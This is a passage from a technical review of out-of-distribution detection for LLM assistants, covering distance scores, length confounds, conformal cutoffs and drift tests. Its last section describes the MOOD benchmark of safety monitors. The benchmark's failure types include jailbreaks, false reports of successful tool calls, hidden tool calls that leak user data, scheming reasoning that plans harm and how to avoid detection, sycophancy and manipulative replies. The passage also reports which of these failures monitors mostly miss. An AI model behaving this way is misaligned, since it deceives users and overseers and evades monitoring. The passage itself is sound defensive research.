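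Prompted models over-accept requests more often than they over-refuse them, though Gemma and Mistral are exceptions. Something similar happens when models judge texts instead of requests. In *MisleadQA* (2026), models recognised nearly every passage that applied to a question but rejected only 62% of the passages whose stated scope didn't match it.

A verdict in words gives one operating point, with no cutoff to adjust. If the bank's assistant declines too many customers, the bank can only rewrite the prompt and test again. When the provider returns token probabilities, the developer can compute an OOD score by asking for a one-word answer and taking log p("no") − log p("yes"). If p("no") is 0.3 and p("yes") is 0.6, the score is −0.69. The bank can then choose any cutoff and compare the score with Mahalanobis distance by AUROC. None of the studies of prompted judgement cited above reports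 such a comparison.

### Unfamiliar requests and wrong answers

Some of the newest work applies OOD scores to instruction-tuned models to predict whether an answer is wrong, rather than whether an input is out of distribution. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) does this by treating each next-token prediction as a classification over the vocabulary.

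One of their scores measures how close the model came to choosing a different token. If z is the hidden state that enters the output layer, w_a the output weights of the chosen token and w_b those of an alternative, the distance to the boundary between the two is

D = |(w_a − w_b)ᵀz| / ‖w_a − w_b‖

For a hidden state z and two tokens a and b, D is the difference between the tokens' logits divided by the distance between their weight vectors, where each logit is the dot product of z and the token's weight vector (with an extra term if the layer has biases). For z = (2, 1), w_a = (3, 0) and w_b = (0, 4), the logits are 6 and 4. Their difference is 2 and the weight vectors are 5 apart, so D = 0.4. The score averages D over the most likely alternative tokens, divides by the distance of z from an estimated average hidden state, and then averages over the tokens of the answer. Small values suggest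 an error.

The average hidden state should be computed from the training data, which only the developer has. The paper instead uses the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary, which is the origin when the output layer has no biases. In a related score, this point gave a higher AUROC (0.661) than an average computed from the test's own training questions (0.628), so it may be worth trying whenever a detector needs a centre and has no reference set.

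On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the boundary score reached AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.78 on commonsense and maths questions, up to about 0.11 above perplexity. These gains are useful for predicting errors, but they don't measure whether the score detects out-of-scope questions, because every question came from the task under test. The paper argues that OOD detection and hallucination detection both come down to measuring the model's uncertainty. That is true for a classifier facing a class it has never seen, but not for an assistant with a stated scope. A bank's customer service assistant, for example, may be certain of the capital of France but still shouldn't discuss it with customers.

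The best source of evidence may also differ between the two tasks. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a baseline from everything available outside the model, including the prompt, the answer, token scores and agreement between repeated answers. They measured how much the hidden states of two instruction-tuned models improved error prediction. On multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden states added 0.039 to the AUROC once the baseline included the full response. On a task of recalling identifiers from security catalogues, they added only about 0.004. The recall task is unusual because an answer counted as wrong only if the identifier didn't exist, and for one of the models the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983. A scope detector that runs before generation has no answer to inspect, so these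 small gains are no reason to ignore hidden states for scope detection.

### Where the evidence comes from

Sorting the results by the kind of model behind them shows how little of the case for each score rests on assistants:

| Model type | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, frozen | Mahalanobis 0.991 to 1.000 on LLaMA and Llama 2 | Mahalanobis 0.67 to 0.96, depending on the test and model size |
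| Fine-tuned to write the intent | Both distances 0.993 or higher on LLaMA-7B; MSP and energy 0.947 to 0.968 | Both distances 0.958 to 0.980; MSP and energy 0.930 to 0.948 |
| Instruction-tuned | Prompted refusal of 25% to 99.9% of exam questions | Prompted detection of 16% to 89% of unsupported intents, 2023 models; best with few supported intents |

The last row has no figures for MSP, energy, Mahalanobis or kNN on ordinary requests. The closest evidence is in an appendix, where Li and colleagues ran their supervised probe on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Detection generally improved with size, and the best layer was at a similar relative depth in all three. This suggests that information about scope remains after instruction tuning. But the probe was trained on OOD examples, and the appendix doesn't compare the models with their base versions,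 so it doesn't show whether instruction tuning improves or worsens detection with an unsupervised distance. Zaera and colleagues name their model only as Llama 3.1-8B, which has both base and instruction-tuned versions.

The distances may carry over to instruction-tuned assistants, because instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights and a model that has to answer a question about mortgages must still represent the topic. But the model prepares its opening words at the last token before the reply, so training on conversations may push that token's hidden state towards the form of the reply (an explanation, a list, a refusal) and away from the topic. A long system prompt also influences the hidden state, and none of the distance experiments included one.

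A developer with access to the weights can settle the question for one assistant in an afternoon. The bank would run the same supported and unsupported messages through the base model, then through the instruction-tuned model with and without the system prompt. At a few layers of each model, it would compute Mahalanobis and kNN distances on the last token and on the average of the message's tokens. It would compare these with the prompted yes-or-no score, which it could still use if it later moved to a model whose weights it couldn't access.

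## Checking what a detector is responding to

A high AUROC shows that a score separates two groups of messages, but not what the score is responding to. If the bank's unsupported requests happen to be longer than its supported ones, a score that rises with length will do well in the test, but it will wrongly flag a customer who takes three paragraphs to report a lost card. Saghir applies two tests that expose this kind of failure. One compares inputs of equal length, and the other checks that a score ranks unfamiliar inputs as unfamiliar when its direction was set without OOD labels.

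### Matching the two groups by length

Some scores depend on text length by construction. Attention entropy, for example, measures how evenly a token spreads its attention over itself and the tokens before it. At position t the entropy can be at most log t, so its maximum rises as the text gets longer. In Saghir's spam data, ordinary text messages average 21 tokens and spam messages average 51. Averaged over a whole text, the maximum is 2.16 for 21 tokens and 2.99 for 51 tokens.

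Length matching removes this advantage from the test:

1. Count the tokens in every test input and sort the inputs into bins by length. Saghir uses ten bins.
2. In each bin, keep equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs by drawing a random sample from the larger group.
3. Recompute the AUROC on the inputs that remain, using the scores the detector has already given them.

Suppose a test has 100 ID and 100 OOD messages:

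| Tokens | ID messages | OOD messages | Kept from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 41 or more | 10 | 60 | 10 |

A detector that outputs only the length bin number has an AUROC of 0.825 on the full test and exactly 0.5 on the length-matched test. A detector that responds to something besides length should stay above 0.5 on the matched test.

Saghir ran this test on Qwen3-0.6B, with ordinary text messages as ID and spam as OOD. D2HScore detects hallucinations from changes in hidden states across layers, and Saghir adapted it to score inputs instead of answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 after length matching, so nearly all of its apparent performance came from length. The AUROC of a one-class version of CED, which uses differences between embeddings and learns from ID examples alone, fell only from 0.890 to 0.828.

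D2HScore looks better than CED on the full test but is close to guessing on the matched test. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a baseline that only counted tokens also scored 0.919 on spam and 0.874 on jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its rules.

That first version called attention-based methods structurally confounded by length, a broader conclusion than the CED result supports. It reported that the four-task averages for CED and two other attention-based scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.53 after matching. The better result for the one-class version suggests that the effect depends on the score's design, so each detector needs its own test.

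Length can also mislead a developer who is choosing a layer. In the first version of the paper, kNN distance on the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has processed the text, detected jailbreak prompts with an AUROC of 0.759 on the full test and 0.389 after matching. At the last layer, the matched AUROC was 0.684. The AUROC for the confidence scores of WildGuard, a guard model, dropped from 0.80 to 0.54.

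A score that correlates with length is a problem only if the in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts differ in length. On a set of ordinary and hateful tweets, CED had a correlation of 0.97 with length, but the two groups averaged 27 and 28 tokens, so length could do little to separate them.

### What matching costs

Matching discards data, including half of each group in the example above, which makes the AUROC less certain. The result also varies slightly with the random draw, so a developer should repeat the draw several times and report the spread. If the bins are too wide, the OOD inputs can still be longer within each bin. To check for this, a developer can score the matched set by token count alone, which should give an AUROC close to 0.5.

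Matching by length also changes which prompts are tested. In Saghir's data, jailbreak prompts average 331 tokens and ordinary prompts 103, so a matched test keeps mostly the shorter jailbreaks and the longer ordinary prompts. The matched AUROC measures performance on those prompts, not on the traffic a system would receive. If pasted news articles are the bank's main worry, their length is real evidence, and a limit on message length may catch most of them. The raw AUROC is the better estimate of performance on traffic like the test set, while the matched AUROC shows how much the detector adds to counting tokens.

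Other ways of controlling for length keep more of the data:

- **Separate AUROCs for each length range.** *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) splits a model's outputs into four equal groups by length and reports an AUROC of at least 0.955 for its detector in each. No data are lost, but small groups give noisy results. On the longest tenth, with 31 examples, the AUROC was 0.865 with an uncertainty of 0.080.
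- **Trimming.** *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) pairs each human text with a machine-written one and cuts both to the length of the shorter. This suits long articles better than customer messages, because half a request may no longer express an intent.
- **Removing length from the embeddings.** *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses linear regression to find the direction in embedding space that tracks length, then projects it out. Its classifier for dubious research methods had an AUROC of 0.92 on new subject areas before this step and 0.79 after it. Length alone reached 0.81 within the original areas. The projection removes only a linear trace of length, so some may remain.

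Hallucination detection has the same problem. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the mean and standard deviation of answer length matched or beat more elaborate detectors, including one that compares the meanings of several answers to the same question. Token count takes almost no computation and belongs in every table of results as a baseline.

### When the ranking runs backwards

A detector can pass the length test and still rank inputs in the wrong order. On tweets that Saghir held out and matched for length, a linear classifier trained on labelled ordinary and hateful tweets had an AUROC of 0.644. Its features describe how hidden states change from layer to layer. A distance score that used the same features but was fitted only to ordinary tweets had an AUROC of 0.444, so it rated a hateful tweet as more normal than an ordinary one more than half the time. The features therefore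 contain some information about hate speech that distance from the ID centre does not capture.

The reason lies in what an average distance measures. Let μ be the centre of the reference examples and m the centre of some other group, after rescaling each direction as Mahalanobis distance does. For the inputs x in that group,

mean ‖x − μ‖² = ‖m − μ‖² + mean ‖x − m‖²

The first term on the right is the displacement of the group's centre, and the second is the group's spread around that centre. The equation comes from writing x − μ as (x − m) + (m − μ), squaring it, and averaging over the group. The cross term disappears because x − m averages to zero.

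Suppose the detector uses nine features. The reference group has no displacement, and its spread is 9 because rescaling gives it a variance of 1 in each direction. If an OOD group has a squared displacement of 2 and a spread of 5.4, its average squared distance is 7.4, compared with 9 for the reference group. The OOD group therefore looks more normal on average, even though its centre is farther out, because its examples vary less.

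An average doesn't determine an AUROC, but an example with one feature shows that the ranking can reverse too. Suppose ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 0.5 and variance 0.36. Ranking by the feature's value, as a linear classifier would, gives an AUROC of 0.67, while ranking by distance from 0 gives 0.43. The classifier learns from labels that OOD inputs tend to have higher values. The distance score ignores direction and is highest for the ID inputs in the tails. The smaller variance of the unfamiliar data also explained why image models assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs they had trained on.

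The bank could have this problem if its supported messages cover dozens of topics and nearly all the unsupported ones are short, similar mortgage enquiries. A Mahalanobis distance with a single mean is more prone to it than the class-based version, because its reference spread includes the differences between intents.

### How far the reversal extends

Saghir found the same contrast on ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot, and the main pattern held after changes to the features and the underlying model. With the procedure fixed in advance, the distance score also ranked inputs backwards on Civil Comments (0.467) and on a set of ironic tweets (0.435). Irony isn't toxic, so the effect is not limited to harmful text. In each of these contrasts, the OOD group had the more distant centre and the smaller spread.

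Saghir then tested the explanation by equalising the spreads of the two groups, keeping their centres fixed, and recomputing the ranking. In the nine-feature example, stretching the OOD group to a spread of 9 would raise its average squared distance from 7.4 to 11, above the reference group's 9. In the experiment, equalising improved detection on some tasks and worsened it on others. A decline is expected when the OOD group is more spread out, because its spread then helps distinguish it. Equalising requires knowing which inputs are OOD, so it can help diagnose a detector but can't repair one in use.

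The reversal does not always occur. In the paper's first version, a Mahalanobis distance on nine features of this kind reached length-matched AUROCs above 0.5 on jailbreak prompts (0.850), spam (0.848), and hate speech (0.605). But Saghir had chosen those nine from a pool of 21 partly by checking which removals improved detection, which requires OOD labels. The later result of 0.444 on held-out tweets may be lower partly because it did not benefit from such labels.

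These results come from one author and mostly from one model with 0.6 billion parameters, though the first version included others of up to 7 billion. Most of the OOD groups are spam, abuse or attacks, not requests outside an assistant's scope, and the reversed AUROCs are only moderately below 0.5. But the identity holds for any embeddings, so a developer can measure displacement and spread on a new system without relying on Saghir's figures.

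### Why flipping the sign hides the fault

A researcher who flips the hate-speech score after seeing the test labels can report an AUROC of 0.556, which looks like a weak but working detector, although the score as designed has an AUROC of 0.444, worse than chance. Flipping after seeing the labels also inflates the results of a meaningless score. With 50 ID and 50 OOD inputs, such a score's AUROC differs from 0.5 by about 0.05 on average, so flipping the score whenever its AUROC falls below 0.5 gives an average of about 0.55.

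A detector also can't use a different sign for each test set in practice, because a running system can't know which kind of unfamiliar input is coming. The first version of Saghir's paper scored inputs by their embeddings from BGE-large, a general-purpose text encoder, without length matching. The AUROC was 0.10 on jailbreak prompts and 0.67 on newsgroup topics. Choosing the sign separately for each would give 0.90 and 0.67, but using one sign for both gives either 0.10 and 0.67 or 0.90 and 0.33.

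Flipping the Mahalanobis distance might help the bank catch more mortgage enquiries, but the message about chest pains, which is far from every banking request, would then count as one of the most familiar inputs. If a score rates the requests that need to be caught as more familiar than ordinary ones, using a different score or training a classifier on labelled examples is better than flipping the score.

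### A checklist before trusting an AUROC

Length is the easiest of these hidden differences to measure, but not the only one. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied scores that predict wrong answers. They proved that random label errors only add noise and pull the AUROC towards 0.5, whereas errors that correlate with the score can favour one method over another. They suggest that vocabulary and writing style could also cause correlated errors. In OOD tests, the label often records only which dataset a text came from, so any difference between the datasets can inflate the AUROC of a score that tracks it.

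- **Length.** Report the AUROC of token count alone, then the detector's AUROC before and after matching.
- **Direction.** Fix the sign before looking at any OOD example, and report results below 0.5 as they are. When one appears, compare the displacement and spread of the two groups.
- **Topic.** Test several unsupported topics separately, and include pairs that share a subject, such as a supported question about card fees and an unsupported one about mortgage fees. A detector that has only met travel questions as OOD may be detecting travel.
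- **Source style.** Take ID and OOD messages from the same channel and period where possible. Otherwise, add supported requests from a second source, such as emails alongside chat messages. If the detector flags those as often as it flags unsupported requests, it is responding to where the text came from.

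## Setting the threshold

To turn scores into decisions, the developer picks a cutoff, and the system flags every input that scores above it. Developers usually start by deciding what share of legitimate requests the system may flag by mistake. The probability that a flagged input is OOD also depends on the share of traffic that is OOD, which the detector can't influence.

### How many flags are right

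Suppose the bank receives 10,000 requests a day, 2% of them OOD, and its detector catches 95% of the OOD requests while flagging 5% of the ID ones. That gives 190 correct flags and 490 false ones, so only 28% of flags are right. If π is the OOD share, r the share of OOD requests caught and f the share of ID requests flagged, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With the same detector and the same cutoff, precision changes greatly with π:

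| OOD share of traffic | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, notes that Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection software in 2000, and thinks people still misjudge how low the false-alarm rate has to be. For 90% of the bank's flags to be correct when 2% of requests are OOD, the detector would have to flag only about 0.2% of ID requests while still catching 95% of OOD ones.

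The bank can estimate π by having staff label a random sample of its traffic. If they find 10 OOD messages among 500, the estimate is 2%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%, so precision could be anywhere from 16% to 42%.

### Why the cutoff needs held-out messages

The examples used to fit a detector get scores that are too low for setting its cutoff. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a model tends to overfit its training data, so a new point will probably score higher than the training points.

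Mahalanobis distances can be much larger for new messages than for the examples used to fit the mean and covariance. If there are N such examples with d dimensions, their squared distances average exactly d, while those of new messages from the same Gaussian distribution average d(N + 1)/(N − d − 2). With 768 dimensions and 2,000 examples, the averages are 768 and 1,249, so a cutoff at the 95th percentile of the fitting examples' scores would flag nearly every legitimate message. Nearest-neighbour distance has a similar problem, because each stored example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

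The held-out messages must also not be used to fine-tune the encoder or to choose a layer, a value of k or the sign of the score. In *SCOPE*, Li and colleagues use 70% of their ID data for fitting, 10% for setting the cutoff and 20% for the final test.

Tuning a cutoff on validation data can miss the intended false-positive rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which studies language models as classifiers for tasks such as spotting phishing emails, aimed for a rate of 1%. The ordinary methods missed that target by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and the overshoot reached 3 points with Claude as the classifier.

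### The split-conformal rule

Split-conformal calibration turns a budget ε into a cutoff with a guarantee:

1. Score n held-out ID messages, called the calibration set.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score as the cutoff, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. Flag any new message that scores above it.

With 500 calibration scores and a 5% budget, 501 × 0.95 = 475.95, so the cutoff is the 476th smallest score.

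The proof assumes only that a new ID message is exchangeable with the calibration messages, meaning that every ordering of the 501 messages is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks. It exceeds the 476th smallest calibration score only if it ranks among the top 25, which has a probability of 25/501, or 4.99%. Ties can only lower this probability. The result holds for any score distribution and any detector, good or bad.

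The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new message. Without it, the cutoff would be the 475th score and the probability would be 26/501, slightly over budget. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) explains that when the calibration set is too small for the budget, the required rank exceeds n and the cutoff becomes infinite, so the system flags nothing. A 5% budget needs at least 19 calibration messages, a 1% budget 99, and a 0.1% budget 999.

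The same rule can be written as a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S(x)) / (n + 1)

If 12 of the 500 calibration scores are at least as high as a new message's score, the message's p-value is (12 + 1)/(500 + 1) = 0.026, so the system flags it when the allowed false-alarm rate is 5% but not when it is 1%. Storing p-values lets the bank change the allowed rate later without scoring the messages again.

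### Where the guarantee stops

The rule limits false flags but doesn't ensure that the detector catches many OOD inputs. A random score would satisfy it while catching only about 5% of OOD messages. Even with an AUROC of 0.84 in the newsgroup test, Li and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance caught none of the MNLI sentence pairs at a 5% budget. This can happen when OOD texts score above most ID texts but below the top 5% of them. On the unsupported Banking77 intents, the same score caught 18%.

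Exchangeability also fails when the ID traffic drifts, for example because customers change how they write, the bank launches a card with a new name, or the developers edit the system prompt, which shifts every score. On Li and colleagues' reworded banking queries, a cutoff meant to flag 5% of ID messages flagged 100% with Mahalanobis distance, 73% with kNN and 13% with the supervised probe. A calibration set can also be unrepresentative from the start. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) tested a conformal detector on two specialised language models. The false alarm rate stayed within every limit set for the eye-care model but exceeded the higher limits for the mental-health model, which the paper attributes to that model's calibration data.

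If the bank draws its calibration messages from unread logs, some will be OOD. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies this problem. Suppose 10 of the 500 messages are OOD and have the ten highest scores. Only 14 of the 490 ID messages then lie above the 476th score, so the detector flags about 3% of ID messages instead of 5%. Fewer customers with ordinary requests are flagged, but the detector also misses more OOD messages than the bank planned for.

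### One calibration set, one cutoff

The 4.99% is an average over all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn, but the bank draws one and keeps its cutoff for months. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the rate for a single cutoff varies around this average, following a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution when scores are continuous, where ℓ is (n + 1)ε rounded down.

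For the bank, the true rate follows a Beta(25, 476) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 4.99% and a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Nearly half of all calibration sets give a true rate above 5%, and about one in twenty gives a rate above 6.7%. The standard deviation relative to the budget is roughly 1/√(nε), so stricter budgets need more data. At a 1% budget, the bank would need 2,500 messages to match the relative precision of 500 at 5%.

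A developer who wants the limit to hold for the specific cutoff in use can choose a higher cutoff. Under the same distribution, the 482nd smallest of 500 scores keeps the true false positive rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. This cutoff flags only 3.8% of ID messages on average, but it also catches fewer OOD messages.

### Testing a stream of decisions

The bank can learn little from a single flag, but a run of flags may mean that its traffic has changed, for instance because another website has started sending mortgage customers to the assistant. Checking for this with an ordinary significance test every day doesn't work, because any fixed-sample test repeated over an endless stream eventually raises a false alarm (Farran, 2026, *When Your Model Stops Working*).

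The test in *SCOPE* avoids this by multiplying evidence. Let R_t be 1 if the system flags message t and 0 if not. The hypothesis under test is that, whatever came before, the next message has a probability of at most ε̄ = ε + 1/(n + 1) of being flagged. The developer fixes in advance a higher flag rate p_1 that would be worth noticing, and computes

e_t = (p_1/ε̄)^(R_t) · ((1 − p_1)/(1 − ε̄))^(1 − R_t)

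E_t = e_1 · e_2 · … · e_t

If the flag rate is exactly ε̄, the expected value of e_t is p_1 + (1 − p_1) = 1, and at any lower rate it is below 1. E_t is therefore like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and never gets a favourable bet. The probability that such a gambler ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality), because otherwise the gambler could expect to profit by stopping there. With α = 0.01, the system raises an alarm when E_t reaches 100, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

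With Li and colleagues' default settings (ε = 0.05, p_1 = 0.30, α = 0.01) and 500 calibration messages, ε̄ is 0.052. Each flag multiplies the evidence by 5.77 and each unflagged message multiplies it by 0.738:

| Message | Flagged? | Evidence E_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5.77 |
| 2 | no | 4.26 |
| 3 | yes | 24.6 |
| 4 | yes | 141.8, alarm |

The evidence tends to grow only when the flag rate exceeds about 15%. In the bank's ordinary traffic, where 2% of requests are OOD, the flag rate is 6.8%, so the evidence shrinks. The OOD share would have to pass roughly 11% before an alarm became likely. Setting p_1 to 0.10 lowers the break-even flag rate from about 15% to about 7.4%, but a large change then takes longer to detect.

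The test also reacts more slowly after a quiet period, because its losses accumulate. After 1,000 messages with 5% flagged, E_t is around e^−200. If 30% of messages were then flagged, an alarm would take about 650 more messages instead of 15. The bank could restart the test every morning, but each restart brings another 1% risk of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one over a month would be about one in four. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a related test that has restarts built in and keeps a single false-alarm limit for the whole stream.

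### A gap between the two guarantees

Ville's inequality requires the flag rate to be at most ε̄ for the cutoff in use. The conformal rule guarantees this only on average over calibration sets. Every decision in the stream uses the same cutoff, so if an unlucky calibration set produces a cutoff whose flag rate exceeds ε̄, the rate stays too high as more messages arrive.

Suppose the bank's cutoff has a true rate of 6.7%. The expected multiplier on ordinary traffic is then 1.08, so the expected value of E_t rises and Ville's inequality no longer applies to it directly. Applying the inequality to a suitable power of E_t (about 0.78) still limits the chance of a false alarm, but to 2.7% instead of 1%. If the true rate were above 15%, E_t itself would grow over time on ordinary traffic, and a false alarm would be certain sooner or later. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, on CLINC150 banking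 requests, the calibrated cutoff flagged 8.57% of ID messages against a budget of 5%. If that were the true rate rather than chance variation in the test sample, the limit would be nearly 8%. The practical effect was small in their own check, which used a stream of sentiment sentences from the same source as the calibration data. Between 0% and 2% of runs ended in a false alarm, depending on the score.

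One fix is to raise the baseline from ε̄ to 0.075. About 99% of calibration sets of 500 give a true rate below 7.5%, so this limits the total false-alarm risk to about 2%, with 1% from the calibration set and 1% from the stream.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) gives an exact solution. Kuang and Xia show that if N earlier messages in the stream had a given rank among the n calibration scores, the t-th message has that rank with probability (1 + N)/(n + t). Summed over the top 25 ranks, this gives a probability of (25 + F)/(500 + t) that the bank's next message, the t-th, is flagged, where F is the number of flags so far. After 12 flags in 100 messages, the probability is 37/601, or 6.2%. Replacing ε̄ with this changing probability restores the 1% limit, but the baseline then rises along with the flags. Kuang and Xia also prove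 that a fixed calibration set limits the power of every test that makes no assumptions about the score distribution.

An alarm also doesn't show what kind of change occurred. With Mahalanobis distance, the test raised an alarm on every run of the reworded banking queries, though the bank could have answered all of them. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that related tests do not in general distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, so someone should read a sample of the flagged messages before changing the system.

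### What to do with a flagged message

A system can respond to a flagged message by asking the customer to rephrase, declining, handing over to a person, passing the message to another service, or answering it and queuing it for later review. The less the response inconveniences a customer with an ordinary request, the more false flags the bank can tolerate.

Suppose that answering an OOD request as if it were a banking one costs the bank 20 units, a needless clarifying question costs 1 and a needless refusal costs 10. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of OOD requests at a 5% budget and 70% at a 1% budget. For 10,000 requests, 2% of them OOD, the costs are:

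| Policy | OOD missed | ID flagged | Cost if flags lead to a question | Cost if flags lead to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 200 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 5% budget | 10 | 490 | 690 | 5,100 |
| 1% budget | 60 | 98 | 1,298 | 2,180 |

Refusing at a 5% budget is worse than having no detector, while asking a question at the same budget is the cheapest policy in the table. In general, loosening the cutoff pays as long as the extra share of OOD requests caught, divided by the extra share of ID requests flagged, exceeds

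((1 − π)/π) · (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss)

At a 2% OOD share, the break-even ratio of added detection to added false flags is 49/20, or 2.45, for a question and 24.5 for a refusal. Raising the false-flag budget from 1% to 5% gains 25 points of detection for 4 points of false flags, a ratio of 6.25, so the larger budget is worthwhile only if the bank responds to flagged messages with a question. The bank can also use two cutoffs, asking a question when the score is above the lower one and declining or rerouting when it is above the higher one. Messages like the one about chest pains should go to a person or to emergency information, since a bare refusal could do harm.

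For a review queue, the natural target is the share of queued messages that are ID. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to conformal p-values, keeps this share below a chosen level q, again on average over calibration sets. The procedure sorts the day's m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and sends the k messages with the smallest p-values to review. With 500 calibration scores, no p-value can be smaller than 1/501, so for 10,000 requests and q = 20%, the queue stays empty unless at least 100 messages qualify. A larger calibration set lowers this minimum. Staff can build one by labelling a random sample of traffic, since the flagged messages alone would not represent what customers normally write.

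## Running a detector beside a safety classifier

A guard model learns from labelled examples to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones, while an OOD detector measures only how much a conversation differs from the reference set. Suppose the bank's assistant, which can now make transfers, tells a customer that a failed transfer went through. If every transfer in the guard model's training data succeeded and was labelled "safe", the guard will probably pass this conversation too. The detector may flag it, because no reference conversation has an error message followed by a confirmation that the transfer succeeded. A developer can run both and act when either score is high.

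### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps to run a detector beside a safety classifier. Published guard models have already been trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that their training didn't cover. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a dataset that leaves out certain known failures. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), lets a monitor learn only from this dataset and a pretrained model.

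The restricted set has 85,164 labelled conversations. Its prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. One language model wrote replies with a chosen level of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each reply was. Another 533,620 examples are for training general instruction following.

The test covers seven kinds of failure. In four of them the prompts themselves are unusual:

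- **Jailbreaks** (583 conversations), such as a harmful request in code.
- **Missing tools** (1,458), where the assistant reports success after a function call fails or pretends to have a function that doesn't exist.
- **Hidden tool calls** (1,488). In one example, the assistant checks whether 17 is prime and also emails the user's profile to someone without mentioning it.
- **Insecure code** (1,998).

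In the other three, only the replies are unusual:

- **Scheming** (1,006), where the assistant's written reasoning plans harm and ways to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy** (2,203).
- **Controlling** replies (1,499), which nudge users into acting against their own interests.

To check whether the failures had leaked into the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for each failure in samples of the training and test data. The model found the failure in at least 92.8% of each test sample and at most 4% of each training sample, except that it labelled 7.8% of the guard's training conversations as controlling. The researchers attributed most of the matches in the training data to the model's mistakes.

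The main measure is recall, the share of unsafe conversations that a monitor flags when its cutoff is set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. Because the cutoff is set on 2,160 of these safe conversations, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 0.8% or 1.2% instead of 1%.

### Adding the two scores

Feng and colleagues built a Mahalanobis detector from the guard model's own last-token hidden states on safe training conversations. They also fine-tuned a separate language model on those conversations and used its perplexity as a score. They then combined the guard with a detector by a weighted sum:

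S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

The weight λ matters because Mahalanobis distances here typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard's logits are much smaller. The rule is to take the largest λ that doesn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations at the 1% false-alarm rate. No OOD example enters the choice. In this invented case, the cutoff sits at the highest safe score:

| Conversation | Guard logit | Distance | Sum, λ = 0 | Sum, λ = 0.1 | Sum, λ = 1 |
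|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, ordinary | −4 | 60 | −4 | 2 | 56 |
| Safe, oddly worded | −4 | 75 | −4 | 3.5 | 71 |
| Unsafe, familiar kind | 3 | 62 | 3 | 9.2 | 65 |
| Unsafe, new kind | −4.5 | 95 | −4.5 | 5 | 90.5 |

With no detector, the monitor misses the new kind of failure. With a detector weight of λ = 0.1, it catches both unsafe conversations. At λ = 1, it misses the familiar unsafe conversation, which scores 65, below the oddly worded safe conversation's 71. The largest permitted weight is just under 0.54, where those two scores are equal.

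Feng and colleagues were less strict in choosing how to read hidden states. They compared six methods on the OOD test sets and adopted the one with the highest average recall, 44.8%. The other five averaged between 39.3% and 40.6%. Part of the Mahalanobis detector's advantage may therefore come from picking the best of six on the test data.

### What the combination caught

These are the recall figures for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

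| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
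| Reported average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The reported averages also include the familiar unsafe conversations, and every monitor in the table catches about 91% of those. On the seven new kinds alone, recall is 31.3% for the guard alone, 38.1% after adding Mahalanobis and 39.2% after adding both detectors. Jailbreaks account for much of the gain, and all four monitors miss nearly all the insecure code and most of the deception about tools.

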